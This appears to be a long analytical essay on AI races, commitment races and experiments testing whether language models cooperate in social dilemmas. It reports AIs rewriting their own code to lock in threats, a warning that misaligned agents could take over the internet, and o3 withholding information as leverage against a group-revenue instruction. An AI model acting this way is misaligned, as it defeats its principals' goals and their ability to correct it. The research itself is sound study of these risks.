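The ability to make binding promises creates its own danger, as in the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If neither swerves, they crash and lose 10 points each. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver's only sensible response is to swerve.

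Two drivers who calculate correctly can still crash if neither can see what the other has done. Let q be the chance that the other driver has already thrown out the wheel. Throwing out your own wheel is then worth (1 − q) − 10q, while keeping it and swerving is worth −q, so throwing it out is better if q is below 10%. If both drivers put the chance at 5%, both throw out their wheels and crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that AIs that choose purely by expected consequences could face pressure to make binding commitments early. Such an AI will usually give in to a credible threat, because by then giving in is its best option. It will also make a threat if it expects the other side to give in. Each AI therefore gains by committing to a course of action before it learns what the other has done, and it may do so before thinking it through.

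In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think about bargaining for a while and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. But they have adopted different formulas for a fair split, so each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war. Both wanted only to protect themselves, and either might have accepted the other's formula if it had waited before altering itself.

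Kokotajlo argues that intelligent AIs could still make commitments that lead to a disaster even a human reader can foresee, because the pressure to commit early pushes them to do so while they are still ignorant. The AIs would all benefit if everyone waited and learned more, but each one gains by committing sooner. An AI that later becomes far wiser than people may have made its commitments when it was less wise than they are, at least in the ways that matter.

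People rarely make devastating threats in ordinary life, but Kokotajlo doubts that this is reassuring evidence about AIs. A person who swears lifelong revenge can calm down, but an AI might rewrite its own code to prevent that. AIs may also worry less about their reputations, and some may be harder to retaliate against. And people do make brutal threats and fight ruinous wars, especially where no authority can stop them. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

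A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) could avoid the disaster. It mainly concerns ASIs that never meet and bargain by simulating each other, but the proposed solution applies more widely. The post argues that there is no great hurry, because an ASI must commit before it looks at its rival's commitment but can delay looking until it has thought carefully. It can also choose a commitment that punishes a greedy rival in proportion to the greed, so that a small disagreement does little damage.

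Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Under the post's rule, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. This wastes 6% of the pie, far less than a war that destroys all of it. The extra punishment is necessary because a side that demanded 70% would otherwise risk nothing, since it would get 70% from a rival that gives in and still keep 49% against anyone else.

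The damage grows quickly when both sides ask for more. If each demands d per cent and follows the same rule, each is left with 200 − 3d:

| Each side's demand | What each side ends up with |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |
| Two-thirds or more | Nothing |

The solution therefore depends on the two sides having similar ideas of fairness. According to the post, superintelligences would likely guess each other's demands accurately, which seems plausible if they understand each other well. It is much less plausible for two AIs built in a hurry by rival governments, each with good reasons to hide how it works.

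Within a few days, the post's author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An ASI might make an exception for any rival that had committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. Giving in would avoid a damaging fight and seemingly not encourage others, since the exception covers only rivals that did not expect it. But if enough ASIs reasoned this way, committing early and stubbornly could still be an advantage, and the race to commit first would start again. The author still thinks that partial punishment could stop a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster.

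Clifton proposes that two AIs agree beforehand to fall back on a second bargaining procedure if their commitments clash, and on a third if that fails. This safeguard does not require a superintelligence. Clifton also suggests that the people overseeing early AIs discourage them from making rash commitments until they understand bargaining better. An overseer who does this risks losing to a rival whose AI commits first, and may be unwilling to take that risk during a crisis.

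## Why competition rewards risk-taking

Rivals can bring about a catastrophe without fighting or even threatening each other. A company may release a product before testing it properly because a competitor is about to release one too. An army may let an AI control its drones before the AI is ready, because the enemy's drones already react faster than people can.

People who build AI say they are under the same pressure. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, acknowledging that no company could afford to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire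 internet. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for slower progress but still rejected a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. (Amodei also thinks that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.)

Accepting a known danger can be logical. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. A government that puts its own survival first will take the 10% risk. It has overlooked nothing, so a more capable adviser who confirmed both numbers would give it no reason to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an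 AI Race* (2026) warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

### How much safety each team gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

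A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, taking more risks rarely changes who wins.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 2, and neither knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and scores 0.5 on average. A team that reduced its safety to 0.9 would win almost 55% of the time, but its AI would work only nine times in ten, so its average score would fall to 0.49. Neither team therefore reduces its safety, and there is no disaster.

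Now suppose each team knows its own skill but not its rival's. If both teams took full precautions, a team with a skill of 0.5 would win only 25% of the time. Cutting its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to 30% and its score from 0.25 to 0.27, so it does. A team with a skill of 1.5 would lower its score by making the same cut, but once weaker teams reduce their safety, stronger ones have to reduce theirs too. The process settles when every team's safety is half its skill. The more skilled team still wins, but the average chance of disaster has risen from zero to 33%.

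If both teams know both skills, only the gap Δ between them matters. The weaker team can overtake a leader with safety *s* only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would score about *s* − Δ by winning that way, and *s*(1 − *e*) by letting the leader win. The two scores are equal when the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, so the leader cuts its safety to that level and no further. With skills of 1.5 and 1.3, the leader keeps a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The average chance over all possible gaps is 42%.

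For *n* teams, the winner's safety in each case is as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

- Nobody knows any team's skill: *s* = μ / (*en*)
- Each team knows only its own skill: *s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1)
- Every team knows every team's skill: *s* = Δ / *e*

The table gives the average chance of disaster that follows from these formulas.

| Race | Nobody knows any skill | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
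|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters half as much (μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and adding teams usually raises it. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

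More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. In every row of the table, the risk is higher when teams know their own skill. Knowing their rivals' skill as well can raise the risk further, though it can lower it when enmity and μ are small. With two teams and enmity and μ both at 0.5, for example, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own skill and 67% when they know everyone's.

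This weakens the claim that better-informed decision-makers are safer, since a more capable AI would presumably be good at working out where each team stood. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance was fairly realistic, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Companies now publish test scores with each new model, and in November 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a known tie is the worst case, with no safety at all. But real companies must also consider their reputations and the law, and they can react to one another over time, whereas the teams in the race model choose only once.

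### A disaster that nobody can escape by waiting

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that even the threat of a huge disaster will not make each side careful if its rival is going to deploy an AI anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first side to deploy gains 100 points if its AI is safe, and the other side gains nothing. Deploying uses up 5 points, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster that takes 1,000 points from each side. Going first then has an expected value of 90 − 100 − 5, or −15 points. Letting the rival go first has an expected value of −100 points, because the disaster would hit both sides equally. Each side therefore rushes to deploy, even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither did.

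Even if the disaster is ten times worse, going first is still worth 85 points more than going second (−915 compared with −1,000). Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a side that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back.

Fear of the disaster can speed up the race when each side thinks it is the more careful one. If a government puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 90% and its rival's at 85%, going first seems to cut the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points. That adds 50 points to the advantage of going first if the disaster means a loss of 1,000 points, and 500 if it means a loss of 10,000. Tan calls this added advantage the "saviour premium". Better judgement should reduce it, because two good forecasters with the same evidence would not each conclude that their own side was safer.

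The rest of Tan's argument depends on the assumption that the rival will not wait. If each side would stay out as long as the other did, both would score 0, which is better than −15.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence gives informed rivals good reason to wait for each other. They describe it as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each can catch only a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if they can rely on the other to join, and the hare otherwise.

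In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected score is 10*q* for holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) for racing. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9 (about 11%).

Winning the race alone is worth little if, as people who favour racing assume, superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A rival who believed this might attack before the project was finished. Tight secrecy would make an attack more likely, but without it the rival could steal the research and keep up. A technology able to defeat any army would also be disastrous for its owner if it got out of control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

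The argument is strongest against a government that wants only security. A leader who would welcome unchecked power at home would score a solo win much higher than 2. The table shows how changing that score affects the other numbers.

| Score for racing alone | How likely the rival must be to hold back before holding back is better |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | Racing is always better |

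In the last row the game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Whether accurate forecasts prevent a race therefore depends on the actual payoffs. A better adviser could correct a government that believes racing alone is worth 12 when it is worth only 2, but will recommend racing if it really is worth 12.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) obtain both outcomes from one model. Two firms that care only about profit continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of the safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

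Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety research moves half as fast. If both firms slow down to match it, each gives up 5 percentage points of growth a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up 10, because its rival's progress keeps hurting it. The outcome then depends on the yearly risk of disaster while the firms are ahead of safety research:

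- Below 5%, the firms cannot sustain restraint, because even slowing down together costs them more than it saves.
- Between 5% and 10%, both would rather slow down together, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races.
- Above 10%, slowing down for a while pays even if the rival keeps racing, so an endless race is no longer stable.

If the risk of a disaster were 4% a year, both firms would race knowing the danger, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about a third. They would slow down sooner if they counted the public's losses as well as their own.

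More capable AI could help by speeding up safety research. If it moved at 80% of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 2% and 4%, and restraint would become possible at the same 4% risk. But this requires AI to speed up safety research more than it speeds up development in general.

### Whether smarter players could change the game

Fudenberg and Koh find that transparency helps, and Armstrong and colleagues' apparently contrary result concerns a different kind of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that learns how skilled a rival is can see how much safety it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that learns how fast a rival is moving can slow down and still speed up again if the rival breaks the truce. In the invented example, with a 5.5% yearly risk and profits discounted at 15% a year, the truce survives only if each firm can discover the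 other's secret progress within about a year. If the risk is 7%, the truce can survive a detection delay of more than four years.

Governments would need something similar. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as the ability of one party to attest to what another is doing. Verification works by changing what each side expects the other to do, so it need not change the payoffs. In the earlier example, inspections that cut the chance of China building a superintelligence from 20% to 5% would make holding back the safer choice for the United States.

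Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that threaten a country's security. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on this work, expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, because it would need enormous data centres that are easy to see and that governments could keep separate from ordinary military computing. They admit that this would change if developers learned to train such a system with less computing power or spread the work over many sites. More capable AI might find ways to do both, but it might also design inspections that reveal only whether a country is complying.

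*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Actual diplomacy is much less advanced. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to talks, which the White House said would begin by November. Days later, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the accord's terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

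Other proposals would change the payoffs directly. One is a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share extreme profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyses this idea using the model from Armstrong and colleagues. A team that will share in a rival's success has less reason to cut corners on safety to win. In the example based on Tan's model, giving the loser 48% of the prize would be enough to remove the advantage of going first. Tan also proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for the damage to everyone. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but the threat of liability might still deter a company that could not tell beforehand how bad a failure would be.

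People have already thought of all these schemes. Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than technique. An AI adviser could help by persuading leaders that the danger is real, but it might also show them how to cheat.

### Selection for less cautious decision-makers

Competition can favour recklessness even if no one decides to be less careful. Imagine 100 companies of equal size, each run largely by AI. Ninety of the AIs are cautious, and their companies grow by 10% a year. The other ten skip safety checks, and their companies grow by 30% a year. The reckless companies start with 10% of the market, but they have 37% after ten years and 76% after twenty, even though 90 of the 100 AIs are still cautious.

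Competition can also reward risk-taking when people choose an AI adviser. A general whose AI keeps recommending delay may replace it with the bolder AI used by a more successful general. Luck strengthens this effect because a reckless adviser can look brilliant for years, just as the government in the earlier island dispute could seize twenty islands without starting a war.

The strongest reply is that reckless decision-makers also fail more often. If more than about 15% of the reckless companies in the example collapsed each year, the reckless group would lose ground to the cautious one. Two models of AI races, *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), assume that a developer that ignores safety may suffer a setback or disaster and lose everything it has gained. Recklessness also may not bring faster growth. In Andon Labs'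 vending-machine tests, GPT-6 Sol earned more than Claude Opus 5 without joining any price-fixing scheme.

Caution can also attract talent. Amodei reports that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in adopting it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks people underestimate it, though he also says commercial pressure in the other direction is very real. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and the effect is limited to practices that candidates can see.

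But failure weeds out reckless companies only if it is fairly common and mainly harms the company that fails, whereas a catastrophe is rare and harms everyone. Suppose the ten reckless companies never collapse, but each has a 1% chance every year of causing a disaster that ruins everybody, including the cautious companies. That risk hardly slows their growth, so they take over the market almost as quickly as before. The chance of at least one such disaster within twenty years is 87%.

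Regulators can deal with this by punishing the unsafe practice before it causes a disaster. If inspectors caught and closed a fifth of the reckless companies each year, the reckless share of the market would fall from 10% to less than 4% in twenty years. Inspectors would only need to notice which companies were skipping their checks, not predict which one would cause the disaster.

A government can close down a reckless company only if the company is within its reach, and no inspector can close down a reckless state. A government may also not want to act if it is in a race itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

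## Whether more capable models cooperate better

The race models assume that teams and governments work out what serves them best and then do it. Actual AI systems may be either more or less generous than that. Researchers can test this by having language models play social dilemmas, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all would be better off if everyone cooperated. If greater capability made rivals safer, stronger models should cooperate better in these games.

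A standard example is the public goods game. Suppose seven players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to pay into a common fund. The organiser multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among all seven, including those who paid nothing. A player who contributes *c* tokens ends up with:

20 − *c* + 1.6 × (total contributions) / 7

Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. A free-rider who contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything ends up with 47.4, and the other six get 27.4 each. Each token a player contributes earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.23 to that player, so someone who cares only about their own total does best by contributing nothing.

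Contributing in a single round suggests generosity or confusion rather than skill. Skill should matter more when the same players meet repeatedly, because a player who free-rides in one round may lose the others' contributions in later rounds.

### Reasoning models and free-riding

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested a one-round game in which four players could contribute to a shared fund that the organiser then doubled. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once, but in only 33 when it had to work through 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut its contributions by more than half.

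This evidence is unusually direct because the model stayed the same and only the amount of reasoning changed. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure its self-interest. Steps like that may have changed the model's goal as well as how carefully it reasoned.

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same four companies.

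| Company | Ordinary model | How often it contributed | Reasoning model | How often it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same model with extended thinking | 93% |

The reasoning model contributed less in every pair, but Claude's drop was small. Claude's was the only pair in which Li and Shirado compared the same model with reasoning on and off. The much larger drops in other companies' models may therefore have a lot to do with how those companies trained their reasoning models, although GPT-4o's results suggest that reasoning can matter by itself.

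In a single round, a selfish player should keep its tokens, so o1 was arguably just better at the game. That defence is weaker when the game repeats. Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds, with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. On average, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. GPT-4o also contributed less over time when it played with o1.

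The prompt did not give the number of rounds and described future interactions only as uncertain, so o1 may have had little reason to build trust.

People often keep groups like these cooperating by punishing free-riders. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models that option in a 15-round game played by seven copies of the same model, with the payoffs in the example above. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Members of the group with sanctions had 20 extra tokens, and could spend each one to give another member one token or take three away.

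The four non-reasoning models never free-rode, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues defined as contributing five or fewer of their 20 tokens. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%. The most generous model, Llama 3.3 70B, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. It relied almost entirely on rewards, whereas the people mostly used punishment.

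Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, which suggests that reasoning doesn't simply make models selfish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran it at three levels of effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. But its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. By the game's formula, contributions of 12.6 should have left each agent with about 47.5 tokens, so punishment removed more than ten. The highest level was run only once, so the evidence is weak. Still, an AI that contributes more and also punishes more could easily leave everyone worse off in a dispute between states.

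### When helping costs nothing

Free-riding in these games could mean that a model cares only about its own score. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the conflict of interest by telling every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and letting agents help each other without penalty. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. An agent could request a piece, send one while keeping a copy, or submit a finished task.

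Yadav and colleagues tested eight models and found a correlation of 0.16 (p = 0.71) between capability and group performance. They measured capability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so capability might still help or harm performance considerably. A simple program that always requests, sends and submits finishes 204 tasks on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79% of that, o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%.

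A group can do badly because its members will not help one another or because they are bad at the work. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues had a program handle one side of the exchange. In one test, the program made all the necessary requests and the model only had to answer them, so a poor result suggested unwillingness to help. In the other, the program answered every request and the model only had to ask for the right information and submit its tasks, so a poor result suggested incompetence. The table gives each group's output as a percentage of the simple program's.

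| Model | Model does everything | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 was nearly perfect when it only had to request information, so it understood the task, but it did very badly when it only had to respond to requests. In its private notes, it often treated information as something to trade, and described one piece as "a great bargaining chip". About 39% of these notes explicitly mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to help but poor at getting the information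 it needed.

The method does not separate the two causes perfectly. When o3-mini did everything itself, it answered 95% of the requests it received, so it did not seem unwilling to cooperate. Yet its group's output fell from 50% to 17% when the program took over the requests. Perhaps the number of automatic requests changed how it responded.

Small incentives helped the models that withheld information. When Yadav and colleagues paid the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information it sent, o3's output almost tripled, to about half of the maximum. Telling the models the best policy (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. It is encouraging that such simple remedies worked, but an instruction to maximise the group's revenue should have been enough for a model that understood the task.

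### Larger groups and longer memories

Millions of AI agents may eventually act for different people, so how they behave in groups of four or ten may be a poor guide to how they would behave in larger ones. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models write strategies as computer programs, some meant to serve the group and others to exploit it. The programs then played social dilemmas in groups of up to 256. Exploitative strategies written by newer models tended to produce worse results for the group than those written by older models. In the public goods game, groups using Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies earned the minimum possible.

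One reason is probably that newer models followed the instruction better. Mistral 7B, a small older model, wrote much the same programs whichever instruction it received, so its "exploitative" strategies were hardly exploitative. If a more capable model does more harm because it carries out a selfish order more faithfully, the fault lies with the person who gave the order, but the harm still grows with capability.

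Willis and colleagues ran a later version of the study with Claude Haiku 4.5 and two newer small models, simulating users who copied whoever was earning more. When the agents played the public goods game in groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and the agents achieved 4% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 65% in groups of four. Small groups are more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them.

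Memory is a capability that can reduce cooperation, even though a player can reward cooperation only if it remembers who cooperated. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven openly available models in four games that lasted up to 500 rounds. They told the models that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. Seeing more of the past reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds, but only 21% when it could see 80.

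The models cooperated less because of what their record of earlier rounds contained. After one player defected and the other retaliated, both moves stayed in that record for dozens of rounds and made cooperation harder to restore. When Liu and colleagues replaced most of the record with invented rounds of cooperation and kept its length the same, cooperation largely recovered.

Larger models did not consistently cooperate more. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see any past rounds, unlike the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. But in the public goods game, the larger model's cooperation fell from 75% with two visible rounds to 4% with 80. Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the most extreme case, with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time when it answered immediately and only 7% of the time when it reasoned first.

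### A disaster that threatens everyone

In most of these games, the worst outcome is a low score, but *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that includes a catastrophe. Each of six players starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends up below 120 units, there is a chance *p* that everyone loses whatever they have left.

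Paying an equal share of the target leaves each player with 20 units for certain. If nobody pays, each player is left with 40 × (1 − *p*) units on average. The group therefore does best by meeting the target when *p* is above one half and paying nothing when it is below.

Four of the five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) paid about the same whether the risk was 10% or 100%. The fifth, Grok 4.20, kept paying long after the fund had reached its target. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when there was no risk at all, which caution can't explain, though a very cautious player might reasonably pay to remove a 10% risk. When Huynh and colleagues asked which choice would earn more, three models mostly answered correctly but then paid the same as before.

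Huynh and colleagues did not vary capability, but their results bear on the claim that foresight prevents disasters. The three models they tested could work out the better choice and still not make it. The models' habit of contributing a fair share happened to protect them when the risk was high, but this habit required no foresight.

Paying exactly one's share protects a group only if every member does it. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents met the target in every game. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six with Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped paying in the last round, the group met the target in only 11 of 30 games. The five Gemini agents had paid exactly their share, so a single missing payment exposed all six players to the catastrophe.

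### Differences between developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 25 models and 38 games. The models behaved much alike in competitive games such as auctions, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model.

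Cooperation fell from 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6% for the newer GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies' models became more capable, so capability alone cannot explain the changes.

Among models of the same generation, larger ones often cooperated more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and its larger Sonnet and Opus models about 70%. This is only weak evidence that capability helps, because Affonso tested the larger models only against programs with fixed strategies, while Haiku also played against other language models. Some of the gap may come from the difference in opponents.

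Models with fairly similar averages can behave very differently at the end of a game. When the players knew there would be ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last one, when nobody could retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Gemini's play is more strategically sophisticated, but also more worrying in an AI that might one day have no reason to fear retaliation.

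### Intelligence and cooperation among people

Greater intelligence can help people cooperate. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, divided university students into groups by their scores on a reasoning test, without telling them how they had been grouped. The students then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against others in their own group. Two players who cooperated earned 48 points each, and two who defected earned 25 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another.

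The high-scoring and low-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Over the session, the rate rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones.

The high scorers were better at sticking to a profitable strategy, but they do not seem to have been kinder. Proto and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the two groups said they cooperated because it was right or felt nice, and the high scorers were, if anything, quicker to punish a defection. The low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but lost them many more later. In games without a conflict between immediate and later gains, the two groups did about equally well once they had found a way to coordinate.

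This is good evidence that better judgement and greater consistency can produce cooperation even between self-interested players. But the effect depended on how likely the game was to continue. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round from 75% to 50%, cooperation was similarly low in both kinds of group, except in one session.

The chance of another round strongly affects whether a player should cooperate. Suppose a player must choose between always defecting and cooperating until the partner defects, and expects the partner to follow one of the same two strategies. With a 75% chance of another round, cooperating is the better choice if the partner is more than 16% likely to be a cooperator. With a 50% chance, that threshold rises to 38%. An intelligent player who correctly sees that trusting the partner has become riskier therefore has good reason not to do it.

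In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners of lower intelligence. Rival AI systems could often compare each other's abilities using published test scores.

### Why the results differ

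Training explains much of the difference between the human and AI results. The students had similar motives whatever their scores, so comparing them came fairly close to isolating the effect of intelligence. But when companies train a new model, they change its tendencies as well as its abilities. Reasoning models have also learned from problems with a correct answer, and the textbook answer to a one-round public goods game is to contribute nothing. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, agents whose cooperation collapsed were more likely to cite this kind of game theory to justify their choices.

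Liu and colleagues made Mistral 7B more cooperative with little change in its capability. They trained it on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. When the model could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in a trust game that was not in the training. Its scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding hardly changed. Almost all the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as much as it learned to look ahead. Still, a little training made a weak model far more cooperative than several stronger ones. Because training can change cooperation this easily, these experiments are a poor guide to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which none of them tested.

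How much a model contributes also depends on its instructions. In the catastrophe game with no risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18 units on average when its instructions were neutrally worded and mentioned no goal. When Huynh and colleagues added that only its own final payoff mattered, it contributed 0.3. Instructions also differed between studies: Yadav and colleagues told agents to serve the group, Liu and colleagues told them to maximise long-term rewards, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal. Governments and companies will mostly tell their AIs to serve the interests of that government or company, so a model's generosity without such an instruction may be a poor guide to how it would treat a rival.

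Under an instruction like that, cooperation depends heavily on whether players expect to meet again. The students played many games with different partners over 45 minutes, so they had time to learn how much cooperation was worth. Most of the AI experiments gave the models no comparable chance to learn from one game to the next. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, the agents' labels also changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation with a particular partner.

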